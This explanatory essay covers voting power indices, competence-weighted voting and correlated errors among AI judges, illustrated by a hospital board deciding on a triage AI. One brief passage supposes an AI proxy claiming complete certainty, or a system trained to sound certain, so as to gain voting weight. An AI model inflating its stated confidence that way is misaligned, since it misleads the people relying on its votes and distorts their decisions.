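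Dubey and Shapley's *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* distinguishes the Banzhaf index, which counts swings, from the Shapley-Shubik index, which counts orders of support. The results are often close, and Napel notes that the two indices never rank the members of a weighted vote in opposite ways. But they measure different things. Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Banzhaf index measures influence over what the group does, whereas Shapley and Shubik had in mind a member's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide.

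The Banzhaf index fits the triage decision better because there is no prize to divide. If the hospital discharges patients too early, the consequences affect everyone, including those who voted no. The case for the Shapley-Shubik index is stronger when members are sharing out a budget, because the pivotal member can demand something in return for the last votes needed.

Banzhaf values, unlike Shapley-Shubik values, don't always add up to 1, so people often convert them into shares, as in the table. Shares can mislead when someone compares two rules, because a member's share can fall even as their influence grows. In an example from Felsenthal and Machover, three members must all agree, while a fourth has no votes. Each of the three has a swing in a quarter of the combinations, which gives them a Banzhaf value of 1/4 and a third of the total power. If the fourth member gets a vote and any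 three of the four can pass a motion, each original member's value rises to 3/8, but their share falls to a quarter.

If every member votes yes or no at random, a member's chance of being on the winning side is one half plus half the unconverted index. With a threshold of 8, management is on the winning side 75% of the time and the patients 50%, the same as if they had no vote. With a threshold of 9, the patients' chance rises to 59%.

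### Nassau County and Luxembourg

The index is named after John Banzhaf, a lawyer whose 1965 article was called *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*. According to Macmillan's *Suggested Readings*, Banzhaf used the index to show that the voting system of the Board of Supervisors in Nassau County, New York, was unfair. Two supervisors from Hempstead had 9 votes each, North Hempstead had 7, Oyster Bay 3, and Glen Cove and Long Beach 1 each. A motion needed 16 of the 30 votes, so any two of the three supervisors with the most votes could pass it, and the other three, even together, could never change the result. The top three had all 48 swings, 16 each.

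Banzhaf may have had the threshold wrong. By some accounts the board required 19 votes, a majority of an earlier total of 36, because it had cut Hempstead's votes without lowering the threshold. With a threshold of 19, each Hempstead supervisor has 15 swings, North Hempstead and Oyster Bay have 9 each, and the two smallest members have 1 each. Every member would then have had some power, but Oyster Bay would have had as much with 3 votes as North Hempstead with 7. Lawsuits over the system went on for about 25 years.

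The founders of the European Economic Community made a similar mistake. From 1958 to 1972, Germany, France and Italy had 4 votes each in its Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because their weights were all even.

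Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome on a Commission proposal, but textbooks often leave out that it could on other decisions. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that decisions that did not start with a Commission proposal also needed the agreement of four of the six states. Germany, France and Italy had enough votes between them but needed a fourth state, and Luxembourg could decide the outcome only when it alone joined them. The study also calculates that if Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had settled their position by majority among themselves and then voted together, Luxembourg's Banzhaf index on Commission proposals would have risen from zero to 0.19, the same as each of its partners'. The three countries did cooperate closely, so Luxembourg probably had more influence than its vote suggests.

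### What the indices leave out

American judges have trusted the Banzhaf index less than mathematicians have. On New York City's Board of Estimate, three citywide officials had two votes each and five borough presidents had one each, although the boroughs differed greatly in population. The city defended this arrangement with the index, which put the largest deviation from equal voting power at 30.8% on matters other than the budget. A calculation based on population, which took the citywide members into account, gave 78%. In *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court called the index theoretical because it ignores party, race and voting habits, and ruled the arrangement unconstitutional.

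Infoplease's *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris (1989)* (2005) describes a 1996 case in which a federal appeals court upheld weighted voting in Delaware County, New York. The county's nineteen supervisors have votes in proportion to their towns' populations.

The judges were right to raise voting habits. The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin. Suppose the manager who runs the hospital's AI panel makes sure that it always votes with management. Together they form a bloc of 8 votes, which decides everything if the threshold is 8. If the threshold is 9, the bloc needs one ally, and any ally will do, so the physicians, with 4 votes, have the same power as the patients, with 1.

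The calculation is still useful for designing a rule. A board choosing its weights today doesn't know which alliances will form over the next ten years, but the index shows how much power the rule gives each member before any alliances form. Once members have a voting record, the board should check who votes with whom.

### Penrose's square-root rule

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, had invented the same measure in 1946, but most researchers overlooked it for decades. He wanted to know how many votes each country should have in a world assembly to give every citizen equal influence.

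Suppose the n people in a constituency vote yes or no and their delegate follows the majority. One person decides the constituency's position only when all the others split evenly. If everyone votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance of that is about √(2/(πn)). A physician in a constituency of 100 has about an 8% chance, while a nurse in a constituency of 900, nine times as large, has about a third of that, 2.7%.

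A person's influence on the final result is this chance multiplied by the delegate's Banzhaf index. A nurse and a physician therefore have equal influence only if the nurses' delegate has three times the index of the physicians' delegate. In general, a delegate's power should be proportional to the square root of the population they represent. On the hospital board with a threshold of 9, the physicians have 7 swings and the nurses 3, so each physician has seven times the influence of each nurse.

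The square-root rule sets how much power each delegate should have, so weights proportional to square roots work only if power turns out to be proportional to weight. The rule also depends heavily on people voting independently of one another. In a passage that Felsenthal and Machover quote, Penrose admitted that people don't vote at random, but argued that nobody can easily predict an elected representative's future decisions. Nurses who share a workload, however, will tend to agree about discharges. Napel shows that if opinions are correlated within each constituency but not between constituencies, and the options lie along a scale, power should be proportional to population rather than to its square root. The nurses' delegate would then need nine times the power of the physicians' delegate, instead of three times. Which figure is fair depends on how alike the nurses think, which the hospital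 could find out with a survey.

Neither version supports counting copies of an AI system as a population, since they agree almost completely.

### The most accurate weights

Weighting votes by competence leads to a different formula. Suppose the right answer to a question is either yes or no, and both are equally likely before anyone votes. Voter i is right with probability p, whichever answer is correct, and voters make mistakes independently.

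A yes from this voter is p/(1−p) times as likely if the right answer is yes as if it is no. Because the voters are independent, the group can multiply these ratios. It should choose yes if the product for those who voted yes is larger than the product for those who voted no. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each voter gets the weight

w = log(p/(1−p))

and the side with the larger total wins. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, present this as the rule most likely to give the right answer. Someone who is right half the time gets no weight, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative one, because the group learns something by doing the opposite.

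An AI reviewer with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.20, the natural logarithm of those odds. A human with 60% accuracy has odds of 1.5 to 1 and a weight of 0.41. Five such humans together hold 2.03, almost half the total weight, but they have no power because the AI outvotes them even when they all agree.

When the AI stands alone against the five humans, however, the odds in its favour are only 9 to 7.6, so it is right 54% of the time. Under this rule the board is right 90% of the time, compared with 77% if all six members had equal votes and broke ties with a coin toss. Adding a sixth human who is right 60% of the time would let the humans overrule the AI when they all agree, but would raise the board's accuracy only to 90.1%.

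Weaker voters can help more when they decide between stronger voters who disagree. Shapley and Grofman consider a group with two members who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than asking one of the two best members alone. Weighted voting raises this to 92.7%. In effect, the two experts decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

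A member's weight depends only on their own accuracy, but their power over the outcome also depends on the other members' weights. In another of their examples, the members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, and the group does best to let the third decide alone. If the first improves from 55% to 65%, simple majority becomes the best rule, and the third member loses sole control despite being as accurate as before.

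The formula also assumes that both mistakes are equally bad, which is not true when deciding whether to send patients home. If one answer is more likely or safer from the start, Shapley and Grofman keep the weights and require a larger margin for the other. Suppose the hospital considers a wrong discharge 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary stay. The weighted votes for discharge must then exceed those against by log 20, or 3.00. The AI can no longer discharge anyone by itself and needs at least four of the five humans to agree. The higher threshold gives the humans back their power, much as it did for the nurses and patients on the board.

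### Competence at what?

All this depends on knowing p. Suppose the AI reviewer scored 90% on the supplier's test cases but is right only 60% of the time about this hospital's elderly patients. The board will still follow it every time and will therefore be right only 60% of the time. Equal votes would have been right 68% of the time, so weighting by competence measured on the wrong task is worse here than not weighting at all.

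Small changes in accuracy matter too. The AI outvotes five humans who are each 60% accurate only as long as its own accuracy is above 88.4%. If an update lowered it from 90% to 88%, the humans should regain the right to overrule the AI when they all agree, but nobody would notice such a drop without a large test. With 100 cases, the margin of error around a score of 90% is about 6 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 2 points takes nearly 900 cases.

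Errors near the top of the scale do the most damage, because the weight for 99% accuracy is more than double the weight for 90%. A supplier whose test cases had leaked into the training data could gain much influence from an inflated score. The hospital should therefore tie an AI member's weight to one version of the model and one kind of question, and suspend it after an update until somebody has tested the new version. A physician's competence also changes, but rarely overnight for all patients at once.

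The problem is harder when there is no right answer to measure accuracy against. Nitzan and Paroush's *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) looks for the best rule for people with "identical objectives" but different abilities. The physicians' question about missed sepsis fits that description, but the nurses' complaint about extra work doesn't, and accuracy scores can't measure how much the nurses' evenings are worth compared with a free bed.

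Shapley and Grofman suggest that where no choice is objectively correct, one could treat the choice that a majority of a very large electorate would make as correct. This would be a bad way to set weights when voters' interests conflict. A bloc that disagreed with the majority on 60% of questions would count as 40% accurate, and the formula would give it a weight of −0.41, so the group would count its objections as support.

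The hospital's decision involves both kinds of question, so it would do better to decide them separately. It could weight votes by accuracy to settle what the triage AI misses and how often. It should then weight votes by population or exposure to decide whether the benefits justify the risk and the extra work. The AI panel has little claim to a vote on that second question.

### Tests on AI votes

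*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the old formula's logarithmic weights for groups of AI models that err independently. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) states that a plain majority is the best rule when all the voters are equally accurate, as when someone samples the same model repeatedly.

The benefit from weighting therefore depends on how much the voters differ in accuracy. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) quantifies this for AI judges that are only slightly better than chance. A standard upper bound on the group's error has the form e^(−E), and moving from equal to logarithmic weights raises E by about 2K times the variance of the judges' accuracies, where K is the number of judges. If the judges are nearly equal in quality, the gain is close to zero, so the hospital could use equal weights and avoid arguing about who is better.

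Adding a weaker model can also lower accuracy. On some questions the second model could correct the first model's mistake, and on others it could overturn the first model's correct answer. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) shows that the difference between the numbers of these two kinds of question equals the gap in accuracy. If the first model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and the second gets 800, the second could overturn a correct answer on 100 more questions than it could correct a mistake. Adding it helps only if the voting rule adopts its answer mainly on the questions where it corrects a mistake.

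Accuracy weights treat a model as equally reliable on every question. Weighting by stated confidence might work better, because confidence can vary from case to case. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on eight classification tasks. The researchers took 16 answers to each prompt and counted the votes in three ways. In the first, every answer got one vote. In the second, an answer got 3, 2 or 1 votes depending on whether the model described itself as very confident, moderately confident or uncertain. In the third, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and that score became the weight. Both confidence methods beat the plain majority, and the numerical score did best. The researchers don't take this as proof that the scores are accurate probabilities, and they advise testing the method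 in the setting where it will be used.

Correcting for overconfidence seems to help a little more. The *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a 2024 comparison by Chen and colleagues in which weighting votes by corrected confidence did slightly better than weighting them by raw confidence or counting them equally. *Roundtable Policy* (2025) reports better reasoning from a confidence-weighted consensus among different models. But it generally states its gains relative to single models, so any kind of vote might have produced some of the improvement.

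Two models with the same accuracy may differ in how well their confidence scores signal their errors. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a standard training method with one designed to produce more useful confidence scores. Single answers were almost equally accurate under both methods, but confidence-weighted voting consistently improved results more under the second. A hospital choosing AI reviewers for a weighted vote should therefore ask for evidence that their confidence scores are reliable, as well as for their error rates.

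Confidence can also be wrong for the same reason as the answer it accompanies. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), researchers had AI search agents rate their certainty from 0 to 100 after answering. The agents' search tools were switched off, but they could still see the documents they had retrieved. If a misleading document has produced a wrong answer, it may well produce a high score too.

*MARGIN* (2026) describes a way to update the weights while the system is running. It multiplies each model's stated confidence by a correction factor, which depends on the model and on how confident it claims to be, then adds up the corrected figures for each answer. Because the factor can change, this could in principle correct for a model that became overconfident after an update, provided somebody finds out reasonably soon which answers were right. A hospital learns within days whether a discharged patient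 has come back, but may wait years to learn whether a policy change was wise.

In these experiments, AI models answered questions with known answers and gained nothing by exaggerating their confidence. But if a board weights votes by stated confidence, its members can choose their own weight. A supplier could train its system to sound certain in order to win votes, and an AI proxy could claim complete certainty every time on its principal's behalf. The board should set a member's weight itself until that member has a record against which others can check its claims.

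## When AI voters make the same mistakes

The logarithmic weights in the previous section assume that voters err independently. Three AI reviewers that read the same patient record and were trained on much the same text probably don't. If they share mistakes, their three votes provide less evidence than three independent votes would, and reweighting the votes does little to fix that.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

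The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for large panels in 1785. His theorem applies when a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each voter independently has the same probability, above one half, of choosing the right one. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time in a group of three and 98% of the time in a group of nine.

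The argument requires voters to err independently, so that their errors cancel out. As independent votes accumulate, the share that are correct settles close to p, each voter's chance of being right, by the law of large numbers. Since p is above one half, the majority is right. But if every voter relies on the same misleading source, adding voters only repeats that source's error.

A secret ballot doesn't make voters' errors independent, because voters still share evidence, concepts and working conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one solution, which is to apply Condorcet's jury theorem to each kind of case separately, since voters may err independently once these common causes are held constant. But this requires voters to be right more often than not on every kind of case, including the misleading ones.

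Suppose four fifths of the hospital's patients are straightforward, and each reviewer judges 90% of them correctly. The other fifth have unusual symptoms, and each reviewer judges only 40% of them correctly, so each reviewer is right 80% of the time overall. Within each group of patients, the reviewers err independently. Five reviewers deciding by majority are right 85.7% of the time. Adding more reviewers makes the panel less accurate, because the larger the panel, the more often its majority is wrong about the unusual patients. A panel of a thousand would almost always be wrong about them, so it would be right 80% of the time overall, the same as one reviewer.

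Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups are fallible but still more accurate than small ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a theorem of this kind that requires voters to be 60% accurate at least as often as they are 40% accurate, and likewise for every other pair of accuracies that add up to 100%. The reviewers in the example don't meet this condition, which is why adding reviewers can make their panel less accurate.

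### The effective number of votes

To measure shared errors, give each voter a 1 for every case they get wrong and a 0 for every case they get right. The correlation r between two voters' records is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. For k voters with an average correlation of r, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey sampling. Averaging k records divides the variance by k if they are independent, but only by this smaller number if they are correlated.

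With r = 0.6, the hospital's three reviewers have 3/2.2, or about 1.4, effective votes. Adding more reviewers with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/r, which is about 1.7. The r in the formula is an average over pairs of reviewers, and individual pairs can differ from it. For example, the two reviewers that share a base model might have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.45 each with the third.

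Leading models from different developers can make highly correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two AI responses. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56 on one dataset and 0.60 on another, so their three votes carried only as much information as 1.41 and 1.37 independent votes (the number of "effective votes"). The majority was right 93.3% of the time on the first dataset, compared with 92% for the average model, and 68% of the time on the second, compared with 71%. The number of effective votes measures how much information is lost to shared errors, but it doesn't predict how accurate the majority will be.

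### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a larger panel of nine models from seven developers. Each model judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391 across the 36 pairs, so the panel had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). If the judges had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Weighting the votes by accuracy raised the panel's accuracy only to 72.2%.

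Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the correct answer was just the most popular one, but ambiguity can't be the main explanation. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of the human labellers agreed, and 1.99 on a different task with fixed correct answers. Kohli estimates that panels of human labellers were about twice as independent as the AI panel.

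Choosing models from different developers helped surprisingly little. Two models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different developers, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. Hossain and colleagues also found almost no difference. Giving each base model one vote would still protect the hospital against copies, but the remaining votes would be far from independent.

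### The error that remains

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, asked what happens to a panel's errors as it grows, and how many approvals it should require. They collected votes from 28 models, 20 with downloadable weights and 8 reached through their developers' or other online services. The models had to approve or reject items in four tasks:

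- 400 factual claims, each with a piece of evidence that supported or refuted it
- 400 solutions to mathematics problems, half with a planted arithmetic error
- 357 short programs, 157 of them with a planted bug
- 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions

Each model voted four times on every item, once with randomness switched off and three times with some randomness, which produced 174,384 votes.

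In their model, each voter gives a proposal a hidden score and approves it if the score falls below a cutoff. The score has a part that all the voters share and a part of the voter's own:

score = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × individual part

Both parts are standard normal variables, and ρ is the latent correlation. Adding voters averages out the individual parts but leaves the shared part untouched. If each voter has accuracy p, the error rate of a majority therefore falls towards

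Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal curve. For p = 80% and ρ = 0.6, this gives about 14%. One voter is wrong 20% of the time and three voters 17% of the time, so even an unlimited number of voters removes less than a third of the error.

The latent correlation ρ between hidden scores can differ a lot from r, the correlation between errors used to calculate the effective number of votes. At 80% accuracy, a latent correlation of 0.6 produces an observed error correlation of about 0.37, close to the average Kohli measured. An observed correlation of 0.6, like that of the hospital's reviewers, corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.84. The remaining error is then about 18%, compared with 14% at a latent correlation of 0.6.

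Li and Hai estimated an average latent correlation of 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones between models with downloadable weights from different families. Estimates for individual pairs varied widely. Across the middle 90% of them, the error that remains at 80% accuracy would range from about 4% to 18%. The averages exclude models that approved or rejected nearly everything, because Li and Hai could not estimate a correlation for them.

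Asking the same model several times adds almost nothing to a vote. Repeated answers had a median latent correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three barely reduced the loss. Letting models reason before they vote does not reliably lower the correlation between them. In Li and Hai's study, reasoning lowered it among eleven models with downloadable weights on three of the four tasks, but made no clear difference among the eight other models where the effect could be measured. In Kohli's experiment, step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation.

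### Setting the threshold by the costs

A majority is the natural threshold only if wrong approvals and wrong refusals matter equally. Li and Hai measure a panel's loss as

share of good proposals refused + κ × share of bad proposals approved

κ (kappa) is the odds that a proposal is bad, multiplied by how many times as harmful a wrong approval is as a wrong refusal. Suppose the three reviewers vote on individual patients and one in ten is not ready to leave, so the odds are 1 to 9. If a wrong discharge is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary stay, as assumed earlier, κ is 20/9, or about 2.2.

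The table gives the loss under Li and Hai's model when each reviewer is right 80% of the time, whether or not the patient is ready.

| Approvals needed | Loss with independent errors | Loss with latent correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1.09 | 0.88 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The hospital should accept a majority vote if the three reviewers err independently, but require all three to approve discharge if their errors are correlated. With independent errors, a two-to-one vote for discharge is four times as likely for a patient who is ready as for one who isn't, which exceeds κ. With correlated errors, it is only 1.8 times as likely, which is too little to justify the risk.

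Li and Hai tested how much such adjustments help. They estimated each model's error rates and correlations on half of the items, used them to choose thresholds for panels of three to nine votes, and measured the losses on the other half. They repeated this for values of κ from 0.25 to 4. On their scale, majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold based on the losses from each type of error, while still assuming independent errors, reduced this to 52.50. Also accounting for the correlations reduced it to 50.77.

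About 82% of the improvement came from considering how harmful each kind of mistake is, which requires no information about correlation. Modelling the correlation changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but lowered the loss by only another 1.73 points (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 2.33). A hospital with little time should therefore assess those harms first. The test items came from the same four collections as those used to choose the thresholds, so the gains could well be smaller on a hospital's own cases.

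### Unanimous approval

When three independent reviewers all approve a discharge, their agreement is strong evidence that the patient is ready. If each reviewer is 80% accurate, unanimous approval is 64 times as likely for a patient who is ready as for one who isn't. With a latent correlation of 0.6 between reviewers, it is only about 10 times as likely. If one patient in ten isn't ready, about 1 in 580 unanimous approvals by independent reviewers will be a mistake, compared with about 1 in 90 by correlated reviewers.

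Kohli's nine judges show the same weakness. They agreed unanimously on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges with the same error rates would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than near-unanimous approval when models err together more on bad proposals than on good ones. Suppose the reviewers all tend to miss early sepsis in elderly patients. When a patient has it, they may all approve. Their mistakes on safe patients are more scattered, so one reviewer often objects wrongly. In one of Li and Hai's calculated examples, with nine voters, eight approvals are better evidence than nine. Their estimates suggest that this pattern is possible for some pairs of models, but the average correlations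 on good and bad items were nearly equal, so a board shouldn't assume it without checking.

### Adding humans to the panel

Humans and AI models learn differently, so they might make different mistakes. Zöller, Berger and colleagues tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), using 2,133 written medical cases, 40,762 diagnoses from physicians and the diagnoses of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They gave each diagnosis points based on its rank on the physician's or model's list and the past accuracy of its source, then added up the points.

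Groups that mixed physicians and models were the most accurate overall. Adding one physician improved every model's results, although most models did better than the average physician. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of cases, and a group of five physicians did so in 55% to 65%. The models agreed with each other more than with the physicians, especially when both were wrong. The cases were written, with the relevant information already collected, and editors may have chosen them partly for their teaching value. The researchers therefore regard the improvement as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. The models tested are also now old.

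Newer studies also find that humans and AI systems make different mistakes. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which tested how well humans and four AI models could spot AI-generated legal evidence, the models' correctness correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 with each other's but only at 0.26 to 0.34 with the human judges'. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of 2 to 16 did better than all-human or all-AI groups.

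Forecasting looks less promising. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and AI forecasting errors were positively correlated, strongly so on one standard set of questions. The researchers tried to make the AI's errors differ by prompting it to correct for human mistakes, argue against the obvious answer or use other information. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

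Voters who make different mistakes help a group only if it can tell whose answer to follow. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared 416 people, recruited through an online service, with AI models on 3,957 items, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two AI models. By the formula above, two AI models count as 1.25 effective votes, while one AI model and the human group count as 1.42.

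Someone who always knew which answer to follow would have been right 78.0% of the time, but none of the practical methods came close. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of using the better of the two sources alone.

Showing people the AI's suggestions before they voted seemed to make their votes less useful. On items that Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, but groups that saw Sonnet's suggested answers were right only 20.6% of the time. This comparison was not designed to establish cause and effect, but a board that wants independent human votes should collect them before anyone sees the AI's answer. Conformity during discussion can also make votes less useful.

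One way to save scarce expert time is to ask a second physician only when the first disagrees with the AI. Zöller and colleagues suggest this method, and *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) studies it. However, when the first physician and the AI make the same mistake, they agree, so nobody would call the second physician.

A medical test could be a better extra vote than another opinion. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) studied seven AI judges that decided whether computer programs were correct, and replaced one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running part of the program's test suite. The effective number of votes did not change measurably, but accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points on the 16.2% of decisions with a one-vote margin. On the rest, one changed vote could not alter the outcome. The hospital could likewise order a blood test whenever its reviewers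 split two to one, although that would not catch unanimous mistakes. In Shu's experiment, the test result alone was more accurate than any of the panels that included it.

### Measuring correlation before assigning seats

Before choosing the panel, the hospital could test all the candidates, human and AI, on the same past cases. The cases should resemble those of its current patients, and the hospital must know their outcomes. Each candidate should vote without seeing the others' answers. The hospital can then calculate the correlation between each pair's errors, separately for patients who were ready to leave and those who weren't, because a shared tendency to approve unsafe discharges is more dangerous than a shared tendency to delay safe ones.

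Kohli's estimate stabilized after about 200 items, but a hospital may need more. Kohli's judges were wrong about a third of the time, so each made roughly 65 errors in 200 items. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would need about 650 cases to make as many. A smaller pilot can still show whether adding more AI systems is worthwhile. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) used results from teams of up to five AI agents to predict the effective size of teams of up to 30, with an average error of at most 12%. Of the changes they tried, only combining different kinds of model raised the limit on effective size.

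Kohli suggests treating a panel's results with caution if its effective number of votes is less than half its actual number. The hospital's three reviewers, with 1.4 effective votes, fall just short of that standard. The standard is stricter for larger panels. Three voters meet it if their average correlation is 0.5 or less, while nine need 0.125 or less.

The average can also hide a group of voters who make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues altered the correct answers in one dataset so that judges with a known bias were wrong together on some items. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent, but its majority decisions became less reliable. The hospital should therefore read the cases that most candidates got wrong and check whether they have something in common, such as elderly patients with early sepsis.

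The next seat should go to the candidate who most improves the panel's decisions on cases not used for the selection, with the threshold set by the hospital's own costs. This may not be the most accurate candidate left. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a weaker forecaster with different errors can add more than a stronger one who repeats what the group already knows. But independence isn't enough. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the effective number of votes rose from 1.88 to 3.83 on one dataset, yet the majority vote was less accurate than that of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. When the hospital retests a model's accuracy after an update, it should also remeasure the correlations, since two suppliers that used different base models last year may now use the same one.

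## Majority, consensus and veto

The hospital can choose a threshold for its AI reviewers by comparing the harm of a wrong discharge with the harm of an unnecessary stay. On the board, where members may want different things, raising the threshold also moves power from members who want a change to members who prefer the default.

Three large blocs hold 4 of the board's 15 votes each, the nurses hold 2 and the patients 1. Each vote added to the threshold for passing a motion reduces the number needed to stop it by one. A motion that needs 8 votes to pass takes 8 to stop, but one that needs 12 takes only 4, so any large bloc can stop it alone. The nurses can stop a motion alone once the threshold reaches 14, and the patients only when it is 15, which is unanimity. A group too small to pass a motion but large enough to stop one is called a blocking minority.

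The power to block is useful only to members who find the default acceptable. A high threshold helps the nurses if they want to keep the triage AI out, but works against them if the AI is already discharging patients and they want to switch it off, because any large bloc can keep it running. An essay in the online forum Liberty Matters (2015) argues more generally that nobody could have a veto unless the default were that nothing happens without everyone's consent.

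The hospital could avoid this by requiring 10 votes to start the discharges and only 6 to stop them. The board would not keep reversing itself, because 10 votes for the discharges leave only 5 against, so at least one member would have to change their mind before the discharges stopped.

### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that the best threshold for a member minimises the combined total of the harm the member can expect from decisions others make against the member's interests and the time and effort of reaching agreement. As more people have to agree, the expected harm falls, reaching zero under unanimity, but the time and effort rise. The argument is in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, available on Econlib.

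Suppose the five blocs had one vote each, and a nurse expected these costs, in invented units, from decisions about discharges.

| Blocs that must agree | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The nurse should prefer a rule that requires the agreement of four of the five blocs. For decisions that could do only half as much harm, the figures in the second column halve and the best rule becomes three out of five. Buchanan and Tullock, who found nothing special about a simple majority, therefore expect a sensible group to have several rules, with the strictest for decisions that could take away people's established rights.

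The cost of deciding rises sharply at unanimity because of bargaining. When four blocs are enough, they can go ahead without one that asks for too much. Under unanimity every bloc is needed, so each can demand large concessions in return for its consent. Management might refuse to approve a safety trial until the nurses accept a new rota. Buchanan and Tullock also count the value of agreements that never happen, so the cost of deciding includes patients' wait for beds while the board bargains.

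Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making* points out that dictatorship is the rule that takes the least time and effort to reach a decision. In Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a rational person would always want unanimity if deciding took almost no time or effort. AI proxies that can negotiate all night would save time in seeking unanimity, but they would not remove the reason to hold out. A proxy that served a stubborn principal well would hold out too.

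The theory assumes that people choose the rule before they know which side they will be on, much as players agree on the rules before a game. Buchanan and Tullock accept that it has little relevance to a society with permanent factions, one of which clearly dominates. This limit matters for the hospital because the nurses know that they will still be nurses when the next motion about workload comes up, so they will probably judge any threshold by what it does for nurses.

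### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, tries to protect dissenters without letting one person block a decision. It has no formal membership, so it would struggle to determine who could vote. It uses rough consensus instead. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains this approach, offering guidance without changing the IETF's procedures.

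The chair of a working group looks for objections and the reasons behind them. If the chair asks whether everyone is happy with format A, people who merely prefer format B will object. If the chair asks the same about format B, those who prefer A will object, and the group will appear deadlocked. If the chair asks whether anyone cannot live with format A, people are more likely to raise only serious problems.

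The group then examines each objection. It may change the proposal, persuade the objector that the problem is minor, or agree that the problem is real but decide that it isn't worth fixing. If the group has properly considered the objection, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector is still dissatisfied, but should explain why the proposal is going ahead. The objector can appeal. Rough consensus therefore requires the group to answer objections but not to accommodate them. This is weaker than the standards bodies' usual definition of consensus, under which no sustained objection from an important group may remain.

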